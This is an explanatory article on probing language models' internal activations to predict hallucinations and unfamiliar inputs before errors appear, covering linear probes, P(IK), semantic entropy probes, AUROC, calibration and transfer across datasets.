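# Reading language models' internal activations to detect uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs before errors appear

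## What is read inside the model, and what is it meant to warn of?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, appends it and repeats. Before it produces the first piece of an answer, the model computes many intermediate lists of numbers, which researchers call activations, or hidden states. These numbers carry some information about whether the answer will be wrong and whether the prompt resembles the model's training text. A monitor that reads them could therefore warn of a mistake before anyone sees it, though the warning would not correct the answer or identify what the model is confused about. Most published experiments use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the method needs access to the inside of the network.

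### An invented sportsman

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which uses an invented name. The model continued with pickleball and correctly described the game. Similar sentences in the model's training text usually go on to name a sport, so a sport is the plausible continuation whether or not any information about the person exists. Researchers call fluent output that is false or unsupported a hallucination.

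The researchers had left out the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant. With that formatting, the same model apologised and did not name a sport. But training a model as an assistant does not remove the problem. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for the best cookbook by Jamie Feldman, who is probably fictional. The model gave a title that they could not find anywhere. When they asked how confident it was, it apologised and offered a second title, which belongs to a real book by someone else.

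How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the question. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) recombines parts of real terms and names to make more than 60,000 non-existent ones (for things such as festivals, battles and diseases, but not people), and measures how often models supply information about them. *HalluLens* (2025), an earlier benchmark, calls this the "false acceptance rate". In *PhantomBench*, the rate across six open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters was 16.2% when the question was whether the thing exists and 33.4% when the question was what it means. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger commercial model of 2025, the rates on a subset of invented terms were 2.8% and 35%. Models seem more likely to answer when the question takes the thing's existence for granted. The averages for single models run from 7.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 73.3% (Gemma 3 12B), but the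 low figure makes Llama 3.1 8B look somewhat better than it is, since it also declines more questions about things that do exist. The models were tested without web search, which Jung and Gonen observed to help in many cases.

### From the prompt to its last token

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. An unusual surname may become several fragments. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, which a stack of layers then modifies. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

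Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the picture that most of this research uses. Every token has a running vector, the residual stream, from which each layer reads and to which it adds its result. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector after layer $\ell$ is

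$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

so at any depth the residual stream is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. In small models the vector has hundreds of entries, in large ones up to tens of thousands. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per vector produces about 1.3 million such numbers for a prompt of ten tokens. A monitor usually takes a small part of that, often the 4,096 numbers for one token at one layer.

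Researchers usually read the vector at the last token of the prompt. Attention runs only backwards, so the vector at "Michael" cannot contain anything about the sport or even the surname, while at "of" the network can draw on the whole sentence. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to look at the last token for any computation that depends on the full input. The model also starts its answer from this position. It converts the final vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and samples from them, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes.

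*FactCheckmate* (2024) trained a probe, a small classifier fitted to activations, to predict hallucinations by Llama-2-7B. Its accuracy was close to the 50% of guessing on the raw embeddings, before any layer had acted, but on hidden states it could predict hallucinations before they appeared in the text. So the useful information arises during the model's computation. The paper also concludes that the difficulty of the question plays no part in the probe's success, but this does not follow, because difficulty may well depend on how the words combine, which later layers represent and raw embeddings do not.

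### Before, during and after the answer

A reading at the last prompt token, before the model has produced any of its answer, is a pre-generation signal. At this point there is no answer to judge. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) accordingly defines the thing to predict as a risk over all the answers $a$ that the model might give to prompt $x$:

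$$p^*(x) = \sum_a p(a \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is incorrect}]$$

The last factor is 1 for an incorrect answer and 0 for a correct one. If the model would answer a question wrongly in three runs out of ten, the risk is 0.3, whichever answer the model produces. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) call this a query-level score in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, and distinguish it from a score for a query together with one particular answer. Because a query-level score is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cannot be used to pick out the good ones.

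As the model writes, each new token comes with its own activations, which a monitor can use to update its estimate. An update's usefulness depends on where in the text it happens. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates a reading taken early in the model's written reasoning, before any answer has appeared, from one taken at the line that states the final answer. Both come before the output ends, but the second can use an answer already in the text.

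Once the model has finished its answer, the monitor can judge the complete claim. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024) compared the hidden state at the end of a question with the state after the question plus a correct or false answer, and found that correct answers changed the state more. A warning at this stage can still keep the answer from reaching the user, though the model has already written it.

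### What the warning might mean

A high score from a monitor may mean that the answer will be wrong, that the model would answer differently if asked again, that it lacks the relevant knowledge, or that the input is unusual. All four plausibly apply in the Michael Batkin example, so it is a poor test of which one a monitor detects.

With other prompts, they do not occur together. A model that learned the watermelon story from its training text would consistently give the false answer to an ordinary question and assign it high probability. A monitor for varied answers or unusual inputs would not flag it. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) give a related case in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. A model trained before 2023 may still say that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, because the answer to the same question has since changed. The input may also be familiar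 when the model lacks the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one that he did not write, but declined to name one by a less well-known researcher.

Conversely, a model can answer a strange input correctly. Jung and Gonen invented the term "entermolecule chemistry", so the correct answer to whether it exists is no. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions of this kind correctly about 97% of the time. High variation between runs can also occur without error. The prompt "Tell me a joke", an example from Yang and colleagues, has many good answers, so a model could produce a different joke each time.

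### Missing knowledge and open questions

The older statistical distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty covers part of this subject. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more data or a better model can reduce it. Shorinwa and colleagues give the example of the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2, which is 5 but which GPT-4o mini gave as 6. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variability or ambiguity in the answer, so training cannot remove it. Their examples are a coin toss and tomorrow's temperature.

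There is a standard formula for the split, which Kang and colleagues set out. It uses entropy, a measure of spread that is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin. Let $y$ be the answer, $x$ the input, $D$ the training data and $w$ the model's parameters, about which the data leave some doubt. Then

$$\underbrace{H(y \mid x, D)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\,[H(y \mid x, w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

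The aleatoric term is the spread that would remain if the right parameters were known. The epistemic term is how much the answer depends on which parameters are right. Suppose the data leave two parameter settings equally plausible, and one gives "Paris" with certainty while the other gives "Lyon" with certainty. Their average gives each city 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic because neither setting has any spread of its own. If both settings instead give heads and tails 50% each, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric. The averaged probabilities alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

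For language models, the formula is mostly a conceptual guide. Kang and colleagues note that it cannot be applied directly because nobody knows the true distribution of answers, and that the usual approximations need additions such as several independently trained networks. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) adds that a model may have the answer and still produce several valid wordings of it. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split too crude for language models, though useful as a foundation.

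Experimenters tend to avoid this problem by choosing questions with one right answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses factual and mathematical questions and treats any remaining ambiguity as negligible, though it notes that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate fully. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) uses multiple choice for the same purpose. This is a reasonable way to isolate missing knowledge, but it means that a good result on trivia gives little reason to expect a good result on requests for advice or stories.

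### Unfamiliar to the model, or to the detector

An input is "out of distribution", or OOD, for a system if it is unlike the data the system was trained on. Two systems matter here, the language model and the detector that reads its activations. The model trained on an enormous body of text, but the detector may have trained on only a few thousand trivia questions. A routine question about contract law is then OOD for the detector, though not for the model, and a low risk score for it means very little. Yang and colleagues describe an attempt to train a language model to predict whether its own answers would be correct, which gave promising results but generalized poorly to other kinds of data. Detectors that measure distance from familiar activations depend on their reference set in the same way.

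Unfamiliarity to the model is harder to establish because outsiders can rarely search its training data. Jung and Gonen counted a concept as non-existent if it had no exact match in Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. They identify only one of the models they tested, OLMo-7B, as having trained on Dolma. For the others, searching Dolma is probably a decent substitute for searching the training data. Their results also suggest that unfamiliarity comes in degrees. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate for rare real concepts and 0.322 with the rate for common ones.

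### Scoring the warning

Output confidence is an alternative to reading activations. It is a score built from the probabilities the model already computes for each token it writes, so it takes little extra compute. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is 0.4. Output confidence is separate from what the model writes when asked how sure it is. In one exchange that Shorinwa and colleagues show, a model described itself as "100% confident" in a false figure for the lowest temperature in Antarctica.

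Output confidence has known weaknesses. The probabilities reflect how plausible a continuation is as text, which only partly tracks whether it is true. Kang and colleagues add that the model produces a new distribution at every token, so someone has to choose how to combine them. In the Batkin case, the guess is in the first word or so. The description of pickleball that follows is accurate and probably scored high, so averaging over the whole answer could obscure the one token that mattered.

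Most studies compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Suppose a detector gives two errors scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The error at 0.9 outranks all three correct answers, and the error at 0.4 outranks two of them. Five of the six pairs of an error and a correct answer are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

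AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten leaves it at 0.83 but makes the scores useless as probabilities, since they now average 0.044 although two of the five answers were wrong. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among answers with a stated risk of 0.3, about 30% should turn out wrong. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups answers of similar confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers. Conversely, a monitor that gave all five answers a risk of 0.4 would match the error rate exactly but have an AUROC of 0.5, because it could not distinguish between the answers.

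Adjusting the scores while preserving their order can correct calibration without changing the AUROC, which is one reason to care more about ranking at first. A user deciding whether to act on a single answer needs both good ranking and good calibration.

An AUROC for activations alone also does not show whether they add anything to output confidence. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the output-side information available at inference time into one strong baseline. Adding hidden states to it raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended generation, or four more correctly ordered pairs in a thousand, and by about 0.039 on multiple choice.

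## How are activations turned into an uncertainty score?

Researchers use a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer will be wrong, because people can't tell this by looking at the numbers themselves. They record activations for many questions, check which ones the model answered correctly, and fit the probe to separate the two groups. The probe's output for a new question is the uncertainty score.

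### Building a probe

The researcher starts with questions that have reference answers, commonly from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. As the model processes each question, the researcher saves its activations, often from every layer, since the model computes them anyway. The model then writes one answer by taking the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), or the researcher samples several answers to see how much they vary.

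Each answer then needs a label for whether it is correct. This is easy for multiple choice but harder for free text, where a correct answer may share few words with the reference, so many researchers now use a second language model to judge correctness. The probe learns to predict its training labels, including mistaken ones. With several sampled answers per question, the label can be the fraction of those answers that are wrong, which estimates the risk $p^*(x)$ defined earlier.

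The next choice is which token and layer to read activations from. The last token of the prompt gives a signal before generation, and the last token of the answer allows a check on the finished text. There is no general rule for choosing the layer. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that the best layer was 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Mistral-7B and 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. They chose layers by cross-validation, which means splitting the training data into five parts, fitting a probe on four, scoring it on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been used for scoring. Choosing the layer that does best on the final test data would be simpler but would overstate the probe's performance.

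The choice of layer seems to matter little. In the same experiments, averaging the probes from the five best layers gave an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the best single layer, chosen with hindsight, and 0.941 for the middle layer. Scoring all the layers and fitting the five probes took about 35 seconds on one graphics processor for 5,000 examples.

Finally, the researcher tests the probe on questions not used to fit it. The probe can still score well for a superficial reason, such as wrong answers being longer. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, checked for this by using answer length, prompt length and the number of digits each as a detector. On TriviaQA, these detectors did little better than guessing or were weakly related to correctness in the opposite direction. He also shuffled the correctness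 labels, which removes any real relationship between them and the model's internals, so a probe that still did well would point to a leak in the experiment. Neither check shows that the probe will work on different kinds of questions. Testing that requires data from another topic, dataset or kind of task.

### P(IK) and the true-false classifier

An early version of this idea also changed the language model itself. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. The model wrote 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were correct, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", so the best prediction was two thirds. An extra output, called a value head, made the prediction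 at the last token of the question, before the model wrote an answer.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes training the whole model together with the new output, P(IK). P(IK) is therefore not a probe in the strict sense, because the training could change the activations as well as the way they are read. It also measures how likely the model is to answer correctly, which is not quite the same as whether it knows the answer. The paper credits Owain Evans with the example of a model that is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks a number at random, which will be right about three times in four.

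On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter version reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was very well calibrated. When trained on trivia alone, it had mixed results on other tasks, scoring 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and 0.606 on LAMBADA (completing passages from stories). Adding arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA to the training data raised the score to 0.853 on LAMBADA and to 0.752 on GSM8K, although GSM8K was still absent from the training data. Calibration transferred poorly, as the trivia-trained version was mostly underconfident on the new tasks and gave low probabilities to nearly everything on LAMBADA.

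P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although it was trained only on questions without added context. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Irrelevant hints lowered the score on math problems, which suggests that extra text alone does not raise it. Hints that led to a wrong answer partly distorted the score, but it was still lower with them than with good hints.

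A predictor of this kind might only be learning which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same architecture but different training text. On the 650 questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. P(IK) therefore carries some information about the particular model, but the average gap of about six percentage points is small. The gap may somewhat understate the effect, because two models this similar are likely to differ mostly on questions that either could get right or wrong by luck.

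Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the language model unchanged and trained a separate classifier on its activations. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly by filling in templates from tables. To make a sentence false, they used a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran the sentences through two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and trained the classifier, a small neural network with three hidden layers, to label each sentence true or false from the activations at one layer. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed just by learning facts about a topic.

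With OPT-6.7b, the classifier's average accuracy was 71% at layer 20 and 64% at the last layer, compared with 50% for guessing. At layer 20, it ranged from 61% for animals to 81% for cities. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% on sentence embeddings from BERT, an older language model. Giving OPT-6.7b some examples and asking it directly whether the sentence was true also resulted in 54% accuracy. This suggests that the activations held information about truth that the model's answers did not reflect.

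Azaria and Mitchell's title claims more than their main experiment supports, because the model was reading sentences it had not written. They argue that a model could write a false sentence even if its activations distinguish false sentences from true ones, because it commits to one token at a time. Given the opening "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false, but few continuations would have been true. A reading at the end of that sentence can therefore use evidence that was not available at the start.

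The classifier was trained only on affirmative sentences. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that it failed when Levinstein and Herrmann later tested it on negated ones. It had learned something that correlated with truth only in affirmative sentences. According to *Truth is Universal*, a linear classifier trained on both affirmative and negated sentences about one topic can generalize to other topics. What a probe learns therefore depends a good deal on which examples the researcher includes in training.

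### The arithmetic of a linear probe

Many later probes are simpler than that three-layer network. The simplest uses only two averages. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean activation for correct answers and $\mu_i$ the mean for incorrect ones. The probe's direction $d$ runs from the incorrect mean to the correct one, and $m$ is the point halfway between them:

$$d = \mu_c - \mu_i, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_c + \mu_i), \qquad s(h) = \frac{d \cdot (h - m)}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

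The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and $\lVert d \rVert$ is the length of $d$. The score $s(h)$ measures how far the activation $h$ lies from the midpoint along this direction. It is positive on the correct side and negative on the incorrect side, so a monitor would flip the sign to get a risk score.

Suppose activations had two entries instead of 4,096, with a mean of $(3, 1)$ for correct answers and $(0, -3)$ for incorrect ones. The difference between the means is $d = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and their midpoint is $m = (1.5, -1)$. A new activation $(2.5, 2)$ differs from the midpoint by $(1, 3)$, so its score is $(3 \times 1 + 4 \times 3)/5 = 3$ and the probe predicts a correct answer. The activation $(0.5, -2)$ differs from the midpoint by $(-1, -1)$, so its score is $-7/5 = -1.4$ and the probe predicts an error.

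Logistic regression also uses a weighted sum, but it turns the sum into a probability and learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from individual examples:

$$p(\text{correct} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

It chooses the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_{j} \big[\, y_j \log p_j + (1 - y_j) \log (1 - p_j) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ is correct and 0 if not, and $p_j$ is the predicted probability. The sum becomes large when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term keeps the weights small, which is important when there are thousands of weights and perhaps only a thousand examples. van Dijk instead penalised the absolute sizes of the weights, which tends to set many of them to exactly zero. With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = -0.1$, the weighted sums for the two activations above are again 3 and $-1.4$, and the probabilities of a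 correct answer are 0.95 and 0.20.

Logistic regression usually finds a different direction, because it accounts for how much each entry varies among answers of the same class. Suppose that the second entry has a variance of 16 within each class, against 1 for the first, and that the two vary independently. Fisher's linear discriminant would then divide each entry of $d$ by its variance, giving weights of $(3, 0.25)$, and logistic regression would tend towards similar weights. This can reverse a prediction. The activation $(0.5, 1)$ differs from the midpoint by $(-1, 2)$. The difference-of-means probe gives it a score of 1, on the correct side, but the new weights give $-3 + 0.5 = -2.5$, on the incorrect side.

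Lee and colleagues compared probe designs on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. The difference-of-means direction had an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. None of twelve more elaborate designs did better than logistic regression. These figures come from ready-made pairs of factual and hallucinated examples, not from answers the model had just written, so they probably overstate how well a probe would catch a model's own errors.

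The researchers also removed the difference-of-means direction from the activations, and the AUROC fell to 0.499. They take this as evidence that the signal is mostly a shift of the mean. However, a linear classifier can barely separate two classes whose means coincide, so the result would be much the same if the classes also differed in some non-linear way. The more elaborate classifiers detected no additional signal, which is better evidence for keeping probes simple.

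### Predicting the spread of answers

The probes described so far need someone to decide which answers are correct. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by training a probe to predict how much a model's answers would vary, using semantic entropy, a measure Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. The idea is that a model that has the answer will tend to repeat it, while a model that is making one up may give a different answer each time.

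Counting different strings would not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. So the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Two answers share a group if each implies the other, which a second language model decides. If $n_k$ of the $N$ answers fall into group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} \ln \frac{n_k}{N}$$

Suppose that seven of the ten answers mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Nice. Then

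$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

The unit is the nat, the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give $\ln 10$, or about 2.30.

Semantic entropy works fairly well as a detector, but it requires ten additional answers for every question. A semantic entropy probe needs them only during training. Kossen and colleagues divided the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, placing the threshold so that the values within each group were as close as possible to the group's average. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the group from a single hidden state. The probe gives its estimate for a new question from one pass through the model.

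The experiments used four question-answering datasets and models ranging from Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) to Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B. For short answers, the AUROC for telling high from low entropy was between 0.7 and 0.95 when the probe read the state near the end of the answer. It was slightly lower at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The form of the questions explains some of the high values. BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, includes many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different meanings and so tend to have low entropy. A probe could therefore do well just by recognising this type of question.

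Another experiment suggests the probes don't rely only on such shortcuts. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had not been trained on questions with a passage. Similarly, P(IK) rose when Kadavath's group added Wikipedia articles.

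A probe trained on spread estimates how consistent the model is, rather than how likely it is to be wrong. The entropy in the example is 0.80 whichever group of answers is correct, but the risk of error is 0.3 if the group of seven is correct, 0.8 if the group of two is, 0.9 if the single answer is, and 1 if none is, as when the correct answer is Madrid. The probe would therefore miss a false answer that the model always repeats, and it could flag the earlier request for a joke.

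Training a probe on entropy requires no reference answers, so researchers could in principle use any questions they like. The resulting probe may also transfer better to new datasets. When Kossen and colleagues tested how well probes detect wrong answers, those trained on entropy and those trained on correctness did about equally well on familiar datasets. On datasets absent from training, the entropy probes scored 0.022 to 0.105 higher in AUROC, depending on the model and the length of the answers. One explanation they offer is that a correctness probe may learn which subjects the model is bad at in one dataset, which helps little in another. Methods that sample ten answers at test time use more compute but still did better than either probe.

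### Comparing the choices directly

Each paper tends to change several of these choices at once, so it is hard to tell from separate papers which ones matter. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, therefore compared 19 kinds of probe input under the same conditions. They used five open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets, with about 1,000 questions from each. Three datasets have short factual answers, two have yes-or-no answers, and two are multiple choice. For each combination of model, dataset and input, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest. They took the inputs while the model was writing or after it had finished, so the results do not cover pre-generation signals.

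The 19 inputs, or features in the general statistical sense, fall into four groups: hidden states or summaries of them, output probabilities, measures of where the model's attention goes, and combinations of these. One attention measure, the lookback ratio, compares the average attention per prompt token with the average per token of the answer so far. If these averages are 0.03 and 0.01, the ratio is $0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75$. Each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) gives one such ratio.

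When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, simple inputs were among the best. The average AUROC was 0.828 for the hidden state averaged over tokens and layers, 0.824 for the lookback ratio and 0.819 for the hidden state of the last token at the last layer. These differences are too small to show which input is best. Most of the more elaborate summaries of how the hidden state changes from layer to layer did much worse, and several scored close to 0.5. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network improved the results for weak inputs but made little difference for strong ones.

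A probe on the average entropy of the output probabilities reached 0.583, while a probe that received the ten highest token probabilities, averaged over the answer, reached 0.753. A good part of the apparent advantage of hidden states therefore comes from comparing a probe that receives thousands of numbers with one that receives a single number. Li, Ma and Wang similarly found only small gains when they added hidden states to a strong baseline of output information.

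The probes did not need many labels, which helps anyone who wants to label examples from their own application. For Qwen-3-8B, performance with the better inputs rose quickly up to about 128 to 256 labelled answers, then slowly. Calibration was less impressive, with an expected calibration error of about 0.15 even for the best-calibrated input and 0.22 for the last-token hidden state.

The probes' performance also depended on how the model was asked to answer. Srey and colleagues compared asking for just the answer, for one sentence of reasoning first, and for step-by-step reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, the probes generally did best with direct answers and worst with the single sentence, though step-by-step reasoning occasionally matched direct answers. They suggest that a short explanation adds stock phrases that carry little information about whether the answer is correct, but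 their follow-up tests of this gave mixed results. On a set of harder mathematics problems, however, reasoning helped Gemma-3-12B to answer correctly and made its errors easier to detect. Direct answers are a sensible default for short factual questions, but there is no strong reason to prefer them for tasks where the model needs to reason.

The labelling method had a clearer effect. The researchers labelled the training answers in three ways: with ROUGE, which counts overlapping words; with AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency; and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a judge. Probes trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUROC. The tests may have favoured these probes, since the same judge decided which answers were correct, but a comparison with a human annotator supports using it. On 100 answers to science questions, the judge agreed with the human 94% of the time,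 while the version of ROUGE based on the longest shared sequence of words agreed 55% of the time. Word overlap did much better on a dataset about less well-known people and things, where ROUGE agreed 95% of the time and the judge 97%.

### The same probes on other tasks

The ranking changed when Srey and colleagues tested probes on a different dataset from the one they had trained on. In the table, the first column of AUROCs averages over all five models, while the other two columns are for Qwen-3-8B only. For a probe trained on trivia, science questions would be a similar dataset, and yes-or-no questions would be a different kind of task.

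| Input to the linear probe | Same dataset | Similar dataset | Different kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, average over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state, last token and layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

Hidden states and the lookback ratio transferred well between similar datasets but poorly between different kinds of task. The lookback ratio was the best input in the second column but little better than guessing in the third. The ratio plausibly depends on the format of the answer, since a model that answers only "yes" has little of its own text to attend to.

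Internal variance, which hardly changed, combines three numbers: how much the hidden state's direction differs between layers, its overall spread across layers, and the average entropy of the output probabilities. With so few inputs, a probe has less opportunity to learn the peculiarities of a dataset. Neural-network probes, which have more opportunity to learn them, generally transferred worse than linear ones.

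Two findings give reason for caution about this result. The second of the three numbers averaged an AUROC of only 0.529 on the same dataset but 0.661 on different kinds of task, even though a change of task should not improve a detector. Srey and colleagues explain that a linear probe with a single input learns little more than whether high values go with correct or incorrect answers. That relationship can reverse between datasets, so a probe may do well on a new one by luck. When they repeated the comparison with Gemma-3-12B, hidden states and attention again lost most of their lead, but the ranking of the individual inputs changed substantially.

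### From short answers to open-ended text

The study's hardest test used longer text. Qwen-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote about 500 subjects, including people, books, cities and inventions. One language model split the text into single factual claims, and another labelled each claim as correct or incorrect. Srey and colleagues then tested probes trained only on the pooled short answers from the seven datasets, about 7,000 answers. For comparison, they trained other probes on 256 labelled claims from one set of biographies and computed scores that need no training. The next table gives the average AUROC over the eight sets of text that neither group of probes was trained on.

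| Detector | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe, trained on short answers | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Hidden-state probe, trained on biographies | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Internal-variance probe, trained on short answers | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Entropy of output probabilities, no training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy from five samples, no training | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

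When there are no labels for the new kind of text, there is little reason to train a probe on benchmark questions first. The plain entropy of the output probabilities did at least as well as the internal-variance probe on all three models, and it requires no labels or access to hidden states. Some other probes in the study were slightly better than the internal-variance probe in the table, but their best averages were within 0.01 of the output entropy's. The researchers describe the probes trained on short answers as a useful starting point in this situation. The internal-variance probe did carry over better than the hidden-state probes, and it takes less computation than drawing five samples.

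The result is different when the probe's training labels come from the same kind of text it is tested on. On biographies like those it had trained on, the Qwen-3-8B hidden-state probe with 256 labels reached 0.782, compared with 0.669 for output entropy. On a second set of biographies, with different people and a slightly different prompt, its score fell to 0.647. The change of biographies and prompt may not explain all of the drop, because the labelling model had reference texts for the first set but not the second. Some of the other averages are also rough. For example, about 95% of Gemma's claims about books were correct, which leaves only around 29 errors to detect.

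The researchers also passed text written by Qwen-3-8B through a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and applied probes to the smaller model's activations. An average of three probes trained on short answers scored 0.694 this way, compared with 0.673 when applied to Qwen-3-8B itself. Using Gemma-3-12B instead of Qwen3-4B gave a lower score of 0.623. So at least some of the signal can be obtained from a different model processing the same text. This is consistent with the small gap between models A and B in the P(IK) experiment, and it means that a successful probe is not by itself evidence that a model represents its own ignorance.

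## How well do activations predict an error before the answer begins?

A probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt can usually predict better than chance whether the model will answer incorrectly. When the test questions resemble those the probe was trained on, published AUROCs for models with more than a billion parameters range from about 0.6 to 0.9. But methods that need less compute often do about as well, and much of the signal seems to come from how hard the question is.

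### From trivia to other facts

A probe is more useful if it works on questions unlike those it was trained on. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained difference-of-means probes on TriviaQA for six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied them to five other datasets without retraining. Three of these ask for facts: the country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, and the country that won an Olympic event. The other two contain simple sums and grade-school maths word problems (GSM8K).

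The researchers compared the probe with methods that do not use activations. They asked each model how confident it was, from 0 to 100%, that it would answer correctly. They also trained classifiers to predict which questions a given model gets wrong from the text of the question alone, which an OpenAI embedding model had converted into 3,072 numbers. The classifiers used either logistic regression or boosted trees, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

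| Test questions | Probe | Question text, logistic regression | Question text, boosted trees | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

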